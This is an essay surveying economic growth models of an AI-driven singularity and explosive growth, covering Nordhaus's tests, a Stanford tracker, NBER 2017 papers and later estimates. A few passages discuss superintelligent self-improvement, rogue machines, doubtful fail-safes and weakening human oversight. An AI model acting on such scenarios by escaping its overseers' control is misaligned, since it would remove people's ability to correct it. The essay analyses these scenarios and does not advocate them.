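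The test for hidden productivity was a reply to Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, who argued that official statistics were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002, so unrecorded progress in computing should appear as an unexplained acceleration of total factor productivity (TFP) in other industries. If better software lets an airline fill more seats, for example, the airline produces more with the same measured inputs, and its TFP rises. Between 1987 and 2014, TFP grew by 7.6% a year in computers and electronics but by only 2.7% in air transport, the next best industry, and there was no general acceleration after 2000.

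Official statistics could still miss gains to consumers. Nordhaus estimated that consumers' spending on information technology was about 2.5% of GDP, and that even if statisticians understated its improvement by 10% a year, they would miss only 0.025 percentage points of annual productivity growth. The correct figure is 0.25 points (10% of 2.5%), which is a quarter of measured TFP growth. That isn't negligible, but it is too small to hide explosive growth.

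### Three versions of the paper

Nordhaus's tests changed between the 2015 draft and the 2017 version. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a set that seems to come from the 2015 draft, including tests of whether capital was getting much cheaper (only computers were) and whether wage growth was accelerating (it was slowing). The 2017 version replaced these with the tests of elasticity and mismeasurement.

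The published version kept the six tests from 2017 and the conclusion that the singularity is not near, but it is somewhat more cautious. In its opening pages, quoted in the investment blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), Nordhaus calls the conclusion "tentative" and presents the tests as a source of early warning.

### Would the tests give any warning?

Hanson responded to Nordhaus's first draft in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He noted that the data contradicted four of its six predictions, and that the best estimates of the elasticity were also below one. But he thought the paper "sets a good standard for future efforts", and he asked whether anyone could find a simple singularity model that fitted the data better. Hanson was right that this is only one possible model. Its failure counts much more against a singularity that comes from gradual substitution towards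 better computers than against other kinds.

In the simplest version of his own 1998 model, for example, growth jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year once machine workers are cheap enough to use. Until then, growth is steady and capital's share is constant, so an economist applying Nordhaus's tests a year before the jump would find no sign of it. One commenter in an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper made the same objection more generally, arguing that if AI starts to improve itself only after it crosses some threshold, the effect is almost by definition invisible in earlier economic data.

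This is a serious objection to using the tests to rule out a sudden takeoff. The objection is weaker if the takeoff has to work through the whole economy, because firms would first have to build a huge stock of machines, which would take time and appear in the accounts.

The extrapolations are linear, but in Nordhaus's model machines accumulate faster and faster, so capital's share should rise faster than its recent trend. The projected date of 2100 is therefore probably too late if the model is right, and it means very little if the model is wrong. Nordhaus called such projections primitive.

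A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion also pointed out that the tests rely on a few decades of data and strong assumptions about how technology works. Roodman's model used twelve thousand years of history and gave a median singularity date of 2047. But it has hardly any theory of production, and Nordhaus's model has no randomness, so neither is clearly more trustworthy. The participant still considered the tests real evidence against an early singularity, and put the chance of one by 2100 below 50% on economic grounds alone.

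Nordhaus also had an answer to the possible objection that growth would run into physical limits. ENIAC, a 1940s computer, used about 55 watts for each operation per second, while a modern desktop uses about 75 watts for ten trillion operations per second. So in principle an economy could cut its use of resources as fast as it expands. The example favours his argument, because early computers were extraordinarily far from any physical limit, which is not true of smelting steel or growing wheat.

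The capital-output ratio is the test that most needs revision. Nordhaus measured each machine by how much work it can do, and expected capital to rise relative to output. But if machines are measured by the consumption forgone to build them, his equations imply that the ratio falls. Once capital earns nearly all income, Y/K grows at rate h, so K/Y falls by about 10% a year in his example. Even when machines are measured his way, the ratio eventually levels off instead of accelerating. Official statistics only partly adjust for quality, so a falling ratio could mean either that no singularity is approaching or that one is well under way.

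### Stanford's twelve indicators

On 10 June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which Brynjolfsson directs, launched a set of regularly updated statistics on AI and the economy. One of them, the lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), updates Nordhaus's tests. The lab first called it the Takeoff Tracker and soon renamed it the Transformation Tracker.

The tracker keeps three of the six tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It leaves out the elasticity because timely estimates are hard to make and interpret. Unmeasured productivity is also left out because nobody publishes regular figures, though the lab plans to add its own. The tracker drops the capital-output ratio because it might rise early in a takeoff and fall later.

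The additions include real interest rates, which many economists expect to rise before a boom, and energy use. The most original addition measures the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counting every stage of the supply chain. A share of 100% would mean that machines could produce the product, and everything needed to make it, without human labour. If that were true of electronics, the industry would come close to the self-copying economy that Hanson described.

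The reading of 1 July 2026 was:

| Evidence for a transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of TFP and of labour productivity; energy consumption; capital's share down the supply chain, both in electronics and in the industry where it is highest |

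The lab fits a straight-line trend to each indicator, usually for the years 1997 to 2019, and allows for the tendency of unusual years to come in runs. It then simulates many alternative histories with the same amount of random variation, but with the trend held flat at its 2010 level, and compares the latest year's average with the simulated values. An indicator above 95% of them counts as strong evidence, and one above 80% to 95% of them counts as mild evidence. An indicator in the bottom fifth counts as contradictory, and the rest are neutral.

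Because the simulated trend stops in 2010, an indicator that has been rising since the 1990s can score highly just by continuing to rise. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab intended this, since it regards a persistent trend as evidence. But the lab describes both of the strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends. They were rising long before companies used language models, so they are poor evidence that AI has changed anything.

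Some indicators would also score high by chance. If nothing had changed since 2010, about 2.4 of the twelve would be expected to score mild or strong, including 0.6 strong. In fact six did, two of them strong. That is more than chance would usually produce if the indicators were independent, but three of them measure closely related kinds of information capital.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated real interest rates neutral in June, and that was the only rating to change in July. The lab's overall verdict, on its overview page *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), is "no decisive evidence of transformation". The July pattern, with capital's share rising and growth unchanged, roughly matches the early decades of Nordhaus's simulation. The same pattern would appear if capital's share had been drifting upwards for reasons unrelated to AI, but growth figures would eventually distinguish the two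 cases.

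## Singularity models at the 2017 NBER conference on AI

While Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in American data, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones asked what kind of economy could produce one. The three presented their answer in Toronto on 14 September 2017, at the NBER's first conference on the economics of AI.

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto organised the conference and later edited the papers into a volume subtitled "An Agenda". The programme, NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists fourteen papers over two days, on subjects such as privacy, trade, market design and the slow productivity growth that Brynjolfsson and colleagues were trying to explain. Aghion and his co-authors had 45 minutes to present a paper that was only partly about explosive growth. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz's paper on wages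 and inequality included some speculation about superhuman machines. The NBER's abstract of the growth paper described singularities and superintelligence as ideas that "animate many discussions in the machine intelligence community", so economists were still treating them as topics for another field.

### How automation can leave growth unchanged

In the simple Cobb-Douglas model, automation raises both growth and the capital share, but neither rose much for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues explained this by treating tasks as weak links. Machines do a fraction b of all tasks and people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one:

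Y = A × [b × (K/b)^ρ + (1−b) × (L/(1−b))^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

The ratio of capital's income to labour's income is then

(b/(1−b))^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

Automation raises this ratio because machines do more of the work. Building more machines lowers it, because ρ is negative and Baumol's cost disease shrinks the share of spending that goes to the cheap goods they make. If the two effects balance, the capital share stays constant.

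For example, suppose the elasticity is one half (ρ = −1), the workforce is constant and there is no other technical progress. The economy could then develop like this:

| Tasks people still do | Output | Capital | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 75 | 67% |
| 25% | 400 | 675 | 67% |
| 12.5% | 1,600 | 3,675 | 67% |

Output and wages quadruple each time machines take over half of the remaining tasks. If automation stopped at 50% of tasks and capital still grew ninefold, output would rise by only 42%, and capital's share of income would fall from 33% to 5%. So automation keeps growth going by letting people concentrate on fewer tasks. With these numbers, an economy that automates 1% of the remaining tasks each year eventually grows by about 2% a year. People end up doing almost none of the tasks, but they still earn most of the income because the few they do are essential.

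The economist Philip Trammell reviewed the chapter for The Unjournal, which publishes signed evaluations of research. He called this model a brilliant insight and a powerful argument that, for the foreseeable future, AI will bring only "more of the same" (Trammell 2023, *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*).

The model has two weaknesses. It assumes a pace of automation instead of explaining it, and it produces steady growth only if automation is the only kind of progress. If machines also get better at the tasks they already do, growth or the capital share will usually rise. Aghion and colleagues tried a version in which thirty years of automation alternate with thirty years of none, and it produced periods of slow growth and a high capital share, much like recent American history. Trammell thought this addition was ad hoc and pointed out that the capital share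 has risen, as the simpler version predicts.

Direct evidence that automation affects the capital share is weak. The car industry bought more than 56% of new industrial robots in 2014. Since 1995, capital's share in transport equipment has risen in America, France, Germany and Spain but fallen in Italy and Britain. Across American industries, robot use between 2004 and 2014 correlated little with changes in the capital share. Robots were still a small part of all capital, so these data provide little evidence either way.

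The same reasoning applies to research. A single round of automation raises growth only temporarily, like any other one-off increase in research effort. But if automation continues, each researcher concentrates on fewer tasks, which has the same effect as a growing number of researchers. With a constant number of researchers and 1% of the remaining research tasks automated each year, knowledge grows by 2%/(1−φ) a year when the elasticity is one half. With Bloom and colleagues' figure of 3.4 for 1−φ in the American economy, that is only 0.6% a year. Gradual automation can therefore replace population growth as a source of new ideas without causing anything close to explosive growth.

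### When machines make everything

Aghion and colleagues next gave four examples of how growth could explode. In the simplest, machines do every task needed to produce goods. Labour then drops out of the production function, which becomes Y = A × K, and twice as many machines produce twice as much. Leaving out depreciation,

growth of Y = g + s × A

where s is the fraction of output that people save, A is output per unit of capital and g is the growth rate of A. If a machine produces half its own value each year and people save 20%, the economy grows by 10% a year even without technical progress. If A also grows by 2% a year, growth is 12% at first, 22% after 35 years and 42% after 70. This is a Type I explosion. In Nordhaus's model it required an elasticity above one, but full automation produces it whatever the elasticity.

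Trammell noticed that A doesn't have to grow at a steady rate. A constant number of human researchers would be enough because A would still have no upper limit, even though their discoveries would raise it more and more slowly.

The economist Seth Benzell, who also evaluated the chapter, objected that s may not be constant. In some of his models, young people save out of their wages and old people spend. Automation moves income from the young to the old, so saving falls, sometimes enough to make later generations poorer. This fall in saving could prevent the explosion, but only if the owners of machines spent nearly everything they earned.

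### When machines do all the research

Full automation of research can have a more extreme effect. Machines replace researchers in the idea production function, so the knowledge added each year is K × A^φ. More knowledge raises output, which pays for more machines, which produce more knowledge. To show where this leads, Aghion and colleagues first replaced K with A, which leaves an equation with one variable. With a constant c for the speed of research, it is

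dA/dt = c × A^(1+φ)

If φ is above zero, this is hyperbolic growth, as in Kremer's and Roodman's models. Dividing both sides by A^(1+φ) and integrating gives

1/A^φ = 1/A₀^φ − φ × c × t

where A₀ is the amount of knowledge at the start. The right-hand side reaches zero, and A becomes infinite, at

t* = 1/(φ × c × A₀^φ)

Since c × A₀^φ is the initial growth rate, the date t* is one divided by the product of φ and that rate. If knowledge initially grows by 2% a year and φ is 0.5, t* is 1/(0.5 × 0.02), or 100 years.

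| Year | Growth of knowledge | Knowledge (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 |
| 75 | 8% | 16 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 |
| 99 | 200% | 10,000 |

Growth would still look fairly normal after fifty years. The date is also very sensitive to φ. The singularity is 500 years away if φ is 0.1 and never comes if φ is zero or negative. Aghion and colleagues showed that the full version, with capital as a separate variable, also becomes infinite in finite time when φ is above zero. But Bloom and colleagues' figure implies that φ is about −2.4 for the economy as a whole. If that is right, automating research would not cause an explosion unless machines also did much of the other work.

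### How much automation is enough

The chapter's most useful result is a condition for an explosion when machines do only part of the work. It assumes Cobb-Douglas functions for both goods and research:

Y = A^η × K^α × L^(1−α)

dA/dt = K^m × A^φ (times a constant)

Here α is the fraction of production tasks that machines do, m is the fraction of research tasks they do, and η measures how strongly knowledge raises output. The number of workers and researchers is constant. Output becomes infinite in finite time if

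γ = η/(1−α) × m/(1−φ)

is greater than one. The two parts of γ describe a loop. Knowledge that is 1% greater eventually supports η/(1−α)% more capital, and 1% more capital eventually supports m/(1−φ)% more knowledge. If the product is above one, each trip round the loop produces a larger gain than the one before. If it is below one, the gains die away.

When α, m and φ are all one half, γ is 2η, so growth explodes if η is above one half. An explosion is harder to reach with Bloom and colleagues' figure of 3.4 for 1−φ. If η is one and machines do a third of production tasks, γ cannot rise above 0.44 even if machines do all the research. If machines did the same fraction of tasks in production and research, that fraction would have to pass 77% for growth to explode. These rough numbers suggest that an explosion needs much more than automated research.

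If machines did everything, 1−α would be zero, and growth would explode no matter how quickly ideas became harder to find. Trammell wrote that this "could have been the paper's headline result" but that the chapter never quite states it.

The condition is correct, but Aghion and colleagues made a mistake in the last step of their printed proof, which tried to show that knowledge grows fast enough to become infinite. Trammell found the mistake and supplied a correct proof. In December 2025, Charles Jones gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which found a shorter proof. Jones published it in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026), where he said he wished he had thought of it in 2017.

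The shorter proof measures capital as k = K^(1−α) and knowledge as a = A^(1−φ). Without depreciation, the equations then become

dk/dt = constant × a^(η/(1−φ)) and da/dt = constant × k^(m/(1−α))

so each quantity now depends only on the other. The product of the two exponents is γ. When it is above one, a eventually grows at least as fast as in the one-variable equation with φ above zero, so it becomes infinite in finite time. Depreciation does not change the condition, because its effect eventually becomes small compared with investment.

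A bigger problem is that the condition holds only for an elasticity of exactly one. If the elasticity is even slightly lower, partial automation can never produce an explosion, because the remaining human tasks eventually limit growth. If it is higher, capital accumulation can produce an explosion without further automation. γ is therefore useful for understanding how the feedback works, but it is a poor basis for a forecast.

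### Self-improving superintelligence

The fourth example is closest to Yudkowsky's foom. Aghion and colleagues divided tasks into cognitive and physical, and assumed that an AI improves its own cognitive ability according to the one-variable equation. If the equation's exponent is above one, the AI becomes infinitely intelligent in finite time.

An infinitely intelligent AI would not necessarily make the economy explode, because physical tasks are essential and better thinking alone would have a modest effect on the production of goods. For an explosion, the AI would also have to speed up research into physical tasks. If every increase in intelligence makes that research faster, with no upper limit, physical productivity becomes infinite too.

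This example adds the least to the debate because it assumes that returns to self-improvement are high enough for an explosion, which is what Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about. But it does separate explosive self-improvement from explosive economic growth, which people often combine. An AI could improve itself enormously and still leave output growing at an ordinary rate, if mines, power stations and building sites did not improve with it.

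### The objections in the chapter

Aghion and colleagues followed these examples with reasons why growth might not explode. The most obvious is that AI may never do every essential task, a possibility they left open. Progress since 2017 has made this reason less convincing for cognitive work than for physical work.

Ideas may also run out, even for an AI that escapes the burden of knowledge. Aghion and colleagues compared research to fishing, where AI may solve a problem with the fishermen but "it would not change what is in the pond". The same limit applies to an AI looking for ways to improve itself. The objection is strong if machines do only research but weaker if they do everything, since γ then exceeds one whatever the value of φ.

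Natural laws may limit how much physical tasks can be improved. Computers are now about 10¹¹ times as fast as Colossus, the British codebreaking machine of 1943. Power plants have improved only modestly, and Carnot's theorem limits the efficiency of any heat engine.

Suppose a superintelligence made 90% of tasks free, and people moved all their labour and machines to the other 10%. Output would rise a hundredfold and then stop if the elasticity were one half, or about tenfold if it were close to zero. So this objection is much stronger against infinite output than against a takeoff, since a hundredfold rise within a few decades would be a larger change than the Industrial Revolution.

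The last objection is that AI could weaken the incentive to innovate. In the chapter's appendix, AI speeds up the arrival of new general technologies, and people then have to invent products that use them. A firm earns monopoly profits from its product until a better one replaces it. Aghion and colleagues argued that if these technologies arrived instantly, products would be replaced so quickly that nobody would pay for human research, and growth would fall to zero.

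Aghion and colleagues' equations seem to give a milder result. A firm keeps earning until people have invented the replacement, which still takes time. If the machine stage took no time, the model would become an ordinary model of innovation, in which firms still do some research. Aghion and colleagues also acknowledged that the problem disappears if machines can do both stages.

Trammell complained that the chapter ends with these obstacles and so plays down its most radical results. He suspected that the authors feared a bad reaction from economists who had heard too many false warnings about machines replacing workers. Aghion and colleagues replied to both evaluators and agreed with all their points.

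### Who would manage the machines?

Patrick Francois of the University of British Columbia, who discussed the paper in Toronto, was less cautious. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"* (Francois 2019), he found the scientists' views compelling and asked what would happen once machines could do everything, including invention, better than people.

Francois's first concern was ownership. Societies reward inventors so that they will keep inventing. Once machines do all the inventing, a country could tax their owners and share the income equally without reducing growth. But the owners would probably resist, and Francois thought they might succeed for a long time, since Soviet elites kept power for decades even without robots. The countries that best protect inventors' profits would probably build such machines first, and they might be the least willing to share what the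 machines produce.

Francois also argued that people would still have work, because someone would have to manage the machines' objectives. Suppose a society programs its machines in 2035 to maximise human welfare, but by 2050 has decided that animals matter too. The machines could not change their own goals, because they would still be following the 2035 ones. People would have to find out what the machines were doing, explain it to other citizens, agree on new goals and put them into effect. Francois expected this to occupy a great many people in a democratic society.

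This is a good argument that nobody can specify a society's goals once and for all, but it depends on machines that allow people to change their goals. Francois explicitly assumed "fail-safes" against rogue machines of the kind Nick Bostrom had described. Yet he also expected that nobody would fully understand how the machines worked, so it is hard to see how anyone could be sure the fail-safes would hold. Human oversight could also weaken. If every important decision had to wait for public debate, growth would be slower, and competing countries would be tempted to oversee their machines less.

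### Worker-replacing progress

Korinek and Stiglitz were interested mainly in who would gain from AI. Their slides for the conference, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, start by asking whether workers' living standards must fall when a new technology replaces them. The written version, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, uses the production function

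Y = F(K, H + M)

where H is human labour and M is machine labour. As in Hanson's 1998 model, the plus sign makes machines perfect substitutes for people.

Suppose national income is $100, with $66.67 going to workers and $33.33 to owners of traditional capital, and the production function is Cobb-Douglas. Adding machines equal to 1% of the workforce raises output by about $0.67, all of which goes to the owners of the new machines. Wages fall, so workers lose about $0.22. Owners of traditional capital gain that $0.22 because more labour now uses their buildings and equipment. Since total income rises, the winners could compensate the workers and still be better off.

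In the long run, people can build as much machine labour as they want, so the limit on growth is likely to be something they cannot build, such as land. The owners of that input then collect all the benefits of progress. Korinek and Stiglitz concluded that a government could tax these owners to compensate workers without harming the economy, because taxing land doesn't reduce its supply. A fixed input would also slow the explosive growth in Aghion and colleagues' fully automated economy, because doubling the machines would no longer double output.

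Korinek and Stiglitz defended redistribution as a substitute for missing insurance. If people could have bought insurance before knowing whether they would be workers or innovators, the innovators would now be paying the workers. No such insurance was available, and today's workers would have to pay a high premium because everyone can already see the risk. This is a problem for Hanson's proposed insurance against sudden automation, which works best if people buy it long before they need it.

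The paper's final section considers superhuman intelligence, either in people who enhance themselves or in separate machines. Korinek and Stiglitz expected such beings to command a growing share of scarce resources and push ordinary people below subsistence, as Malthus might have predicted. This could happen without an attack, because the more productive beings would outbid ordinary people for land, energy and food.

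Tyler Cowen thought the paper left out several questions. In his response, *Neglected Open Questions in the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he pointed out that AI affects people through the prices they pay as well as through their wages. An excerpt published under the same title on Marginal Revolution (2019) adds that the effect through prices depends on whether software or hardware is the main constraint. A company can sell software cheaply to poor customers because another copy costs almost nothing, but it cannot do this with expensive hardware. Cowen warned against assuming that future innovation would rely on software as much as recent innovation had. The amounts companies now spend on data centres suggest he was right, although he had portable devices in mind.

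Cowen also doubted that redistribution would be as easy as the theory implies. Corruption might make it impractical on a large scale, and people who lose their jobs may need status as well as income. Korinek and Stiglitz had deliberately left politics aside, so Cowen's points add to their argument more than they refute it. According to the Cato Institute, Stiglitz and Cowen have since both signed a statement warning that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could bring both great wealth and large-scale job losses.

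### Growth without people

The conference established that standard growth theory implies explosive growth if machines can do all the work, but not how likely that is. Aghion and colleagues did not estimate the elasticity of substitution between tasks, although most of their conclusions depend on it. Benzell suggested that even a small table of existing estimates would have helped.

None of these papers modelled a loss of control. Francois assumed that fail-safes would work, and Korinek and Stiglitz described people losing a competition for resources while property rights still held. In the growth chapter, a superintelligent AI improves itself without limit and then makes everyone else's work more productive. The equations include neither its goals nor any chance that it destroys the economy. Once machines do every task, output in the model would grow just as fast with no people alive.

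## Explosive growth or weak links: growth models since 2020

The models from the 2017 conference gave conditions for explosive growth but hardly any estimates. Since then economists have put numbers into such models, and their results range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to a singularity within six years. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, who study AI and scientific research, write that economics is "far from a consensus" on how AI will affect growth. In most of the models, growth would explode if machines could do everything. The models differ in how much, and for how long, the remaining human work would hold the economy back until then.

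### Workers that an economy can build

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as the world economy growing by at least 30% a year, which would double it in under three years. Davidson compared three views. The first is that growth will stay steady, as it has been for the last 150 years. The second is that growth has sped up over the last 10,000 years and machines may revive that pattern. The third is that nobody understands growth well enough to trust either extrapolation. Davidson took all three seriously and put the chance of explosive growth this century above 10%.

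Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain the mechanism in more detail in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey that first appeared in 2020 and was last revised in September 2025. An economy that doubles its workers and machines can double its output by doing everything twice. If it also doubles its researchers, its technology also improves, so output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. In Kremer's account of history, this effect made growth accelerate until richer people began to have fewer children. Machines that can do people's work would restore the effect, since an economy can build as many of them as it can afford.

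Trammell and Korinek use an estimate from Bloom and colleagues that 1% more research effort eventually improves technology by about a third of 1%. At that rate, doubling research effort improves technology by 26%, and doubling every input multiplies output by about 2.5. If a fully automated economy saves a constant fraction of its output, its technology keeps up with research effort, and its stock of machines initially grows by 10% a year, that stock doubles in 6.2 years, then in another 4.9, then in another 3.9. It becomes infinite after 30 years in total. Under these assumptions, full automation leads to an explosion even though ideas get harder to find at the measured rate.

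Land and raw materials would slow this down, because nobody can build more of them. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%, and note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. If resources keep a 5% share and technology improves by 1% a year, automating production raises growth from 1.5% to a constant 20% a year. If machines also do the research, growth still explodes unless the resource share is above about a third. These results assume an elasticity of substitution of one between resources and other inputs. With a lower elasticity, resources would take a growing share of income and eventually stop growth, though perhaps only after an enormous expansion.

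Trammell and Korinek also argue, partly crediting Hanson, that rising wages would be enough to cause this even if robots didn't get cheaper. For example, suppose ordinary capital earns a third of income, and a robot that can do one worker's job costs $1 million. Their equations imply that firms start buying robots once ordinary capital per worker passes $500,000, because labour is by then scarce enough to justify the price. They conclude that rapid growth will probably arrive eventually, even if current data show no sign of it. If they are right, Nordhaus's tests are more informative about when a takeoff will happen than about whether it will.

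Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, describes how fast automation could cause explosive growth through a large one-off gain in output, without any feedback. If output rose fourteenfold in ten years, growth would average 30% a year over that decade, even if it then stopped. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks, AI that doesn't do what its owners want, and slow automation. They thought most of these were unlikely to be decisive, but were unsure how strictly governments would regulate AI and how soon physical bottlenecks would matter. They put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

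### Three kinds of research that feed each other

AI companies want to automate their own research before the rest of the economy. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, which is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This capacity has doubled about every ten months.

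Automating research but not production has a surprisingly small effect in the standard model. Using Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how much research raises productivity, long-run growth in income per person rises from one third to one half of the population growth rate, after a temporary burst. But that estimate is an average for the whole economy, and research on computers has been much more productive. Trammell and Korinek report that 1% more research effort has eventually improved chips by about 5%, and AI software by more than 1%.

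Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model what happens when these fields help one another. A stripped-down version with three fields (software, hardware and general technology) shows the logic. For each field, let r be the percentage by which its technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%, and let f be the fraction of its research tasks that machines do. More machine researchers lead to better software and better chips, and so to even more machine researchers. They also improve general technology, which raises output and therefore the amount people can spend on chips. Growth explodes if

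(r × f for software) + (r × f for hardware) + (r × f for general technology) > 1

With r at 1 for software, which is slightly cautious, 5 for hardware and one third for general technology, the sum comes out as follows:

| Research that machines do | Sum | Explosion? |
|---|---|---|
| All general research, no software or hardware research | 0.33 | No |
| All software research, nothing else | 1.00 | On the border |
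| All software research and 5% of the rest | 1.27 | Yes |
| 15% of each | 0.95 | No |
| 20% of each | 1.27 | Yes |

Davidson and colleagues simulated the combination in the third row, using recent trends in AI progress, and got a singularity within six years.

The result depends heavily on the value of r for software. If it is 0.7 instead of 1, the sum in the third row is 0.97 and growth doesn't explode. The figure of 5 for hardware is also doubtful, because it rests on the assumption that chipmakers gained nothing from advances in other industries. With r at 1 for hardware, machines would have to do about 43% of research in every field instead of 16%.

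The condition also assumes an elasticity of one between research tasks. If the elasticity is one half and machines do 90% of the tasks, research can become at most 100 times as productive, no matter how many machines there are. But each time machines take over half of the remaining tasks, this limit quadruples. That is why Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion as long as automation advances fast enough. Their model doesn't settle how fast automation will advance, which is the main question. Benjamin Jones (2025) suggests measuring progress in automation field by field, from cancer drugs to software design, by asking how many research tasks AI can do, how good it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the work.

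Even complete automation of research might not remove every limit on growth. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) notes that a second factory making the same goods doubles output, while a second team making the same discovery adds almost nothing. Ten million virtual researchers would have to divide the work among themselves, and some of it has to happen in sequence. Trammell and Korinek suggest in their survey that AI systems might ease this constraint by coordinating much better than people, who can exchange ideas only slowly. They also warn that research may depend on information from ordinary economic activity, which would not grow as fast as the number of researchers.

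### Why infinite software would be worth 2%

Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti make the most detailed case for slow change. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they estimate that if all the tasks that software performs became infinitely productive, Americans would be about 2% richer at most, for the elasticities they consider realistic. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP.

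The reasoning is easiest to follow when the elasticity between tasks is one half. Production then works like a list of jobs that one person does in order, and each job's share of the total time equals its share of income. If jobs that take up a fraction s of the time become instant, the whole list takes 1 − s as long as before. Output therefore rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), or 1.02 for software. For other elasticities the factor is

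(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

which gives these increases in output:

| Share of income, s | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| One third | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| One half | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti use one third as a rough figure for all cognitive work. Jones later used one half in an article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* and still got a gain of only 19%, according to Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the journal's managing editor, Timothy Taylor. The 19% gain matches an elasticity of 0.2.

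The evidence for a low elasticity is fairly good. Jones and Tonetti cite studies that put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7, and in their model the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. A low elasticity is also consistent with the fall in computers' share of business income, from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0%, even as computers became vastly more powerful.

But the formula holds everything else fixed, including the amount of other work people do. Suppose AI did all cognitive work, a third of the economy, and the workers it replaced moved to the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there. The number of people doing those jobs would double, and with an elasticity of 0.3 output would rise by about 48%, not 19%. The formula also leaves out research. AI that was infinitely productive at cognitive work would presumably invent better ways of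 doing physical work, so the 19% is better understood as the gain before anyone has adjusted.

### Acemoglu's 0.07% and Aghion and Bunel's 0.7%

The best-known low forecast also multiplies a share of the economy by a gain. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that AI could affect about 20% of work, and that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that within ten years. He took the average saving in labour costs to be 27%, with labour making up about 57% of costs. Together:

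0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.7%

That is the total gain in productivity over ten years, so it adds only about 0.07 percentage points a year.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied to Acemoglu in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024). They kept his formula but thought other studies supported higher values for the share of tasks AI can affect, the fraction of those worth automating and the cost saving on each. Their estimates of the increase in productivity growth ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of about 0.7. When they assumed instead that AI would raise growth as electricity or the computer boom of the 1990s did, they got 0.8 to 1.3 points.

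So the two sides disagree about data much more than about theory. Because the inputs are multiplied together, a little more than doubling each of three inputs raises the answer tenfold. Acemoglu's 23% came from a study of computer vision, and his 27% from early experiments in which language models helped people with work such as writing and customer service. These choices were defensible in 2024, but they describe AI that assists people, and leading models now do much longer tasks on their own.

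Trammell and Korinek point out that both papers are mainly about production and include little about research. We therefore can't learn much about a takeoff from either estimate. The gain that Aghion and Bunel estimate would still matter a great deal to ordinary people, because it would raise productivity growth by about half.

### Dating seventy years of automation with an AI tool

Jones and Tonetti wanted to base their forecast on the history of automation, which nobody had measured for the whole economy. In their model, either people or machines do each task, depending on which is cheaper. A firm switches to a machine at the moment when the costs are equal, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. This gives

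TFP growth = baseline + capital's share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

where the baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks plus any progress that has nothing to do with machines.

Nobody can observe these improvements directly, so Jones and Tonetti infer them from output per worker, which has risen by 2.3% a year since 1950 after adjusting for labour's share of income. Part of the increase comes from people concentrating on fewer tasks as machines take over the others. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year and the elasticity is 0.3, that part is 1.7%/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year. This is slightly more than the whole increase, so the baseline is −0.1%. Since TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 35%, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

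The figure of 3.6 is a minimum, and it depends on the assumption that the tasks machines take over need at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people and hard for machines.

Jones and Tonetti arrived at the 1.7% figure in an unusual way. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but used OpenAI's Deep Research instead. They had it list a hundred or more tasks that an industry has needed since at least 1950, and estimate how far machines had taken over each one at ten-year intervals. By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in American business as a whole in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

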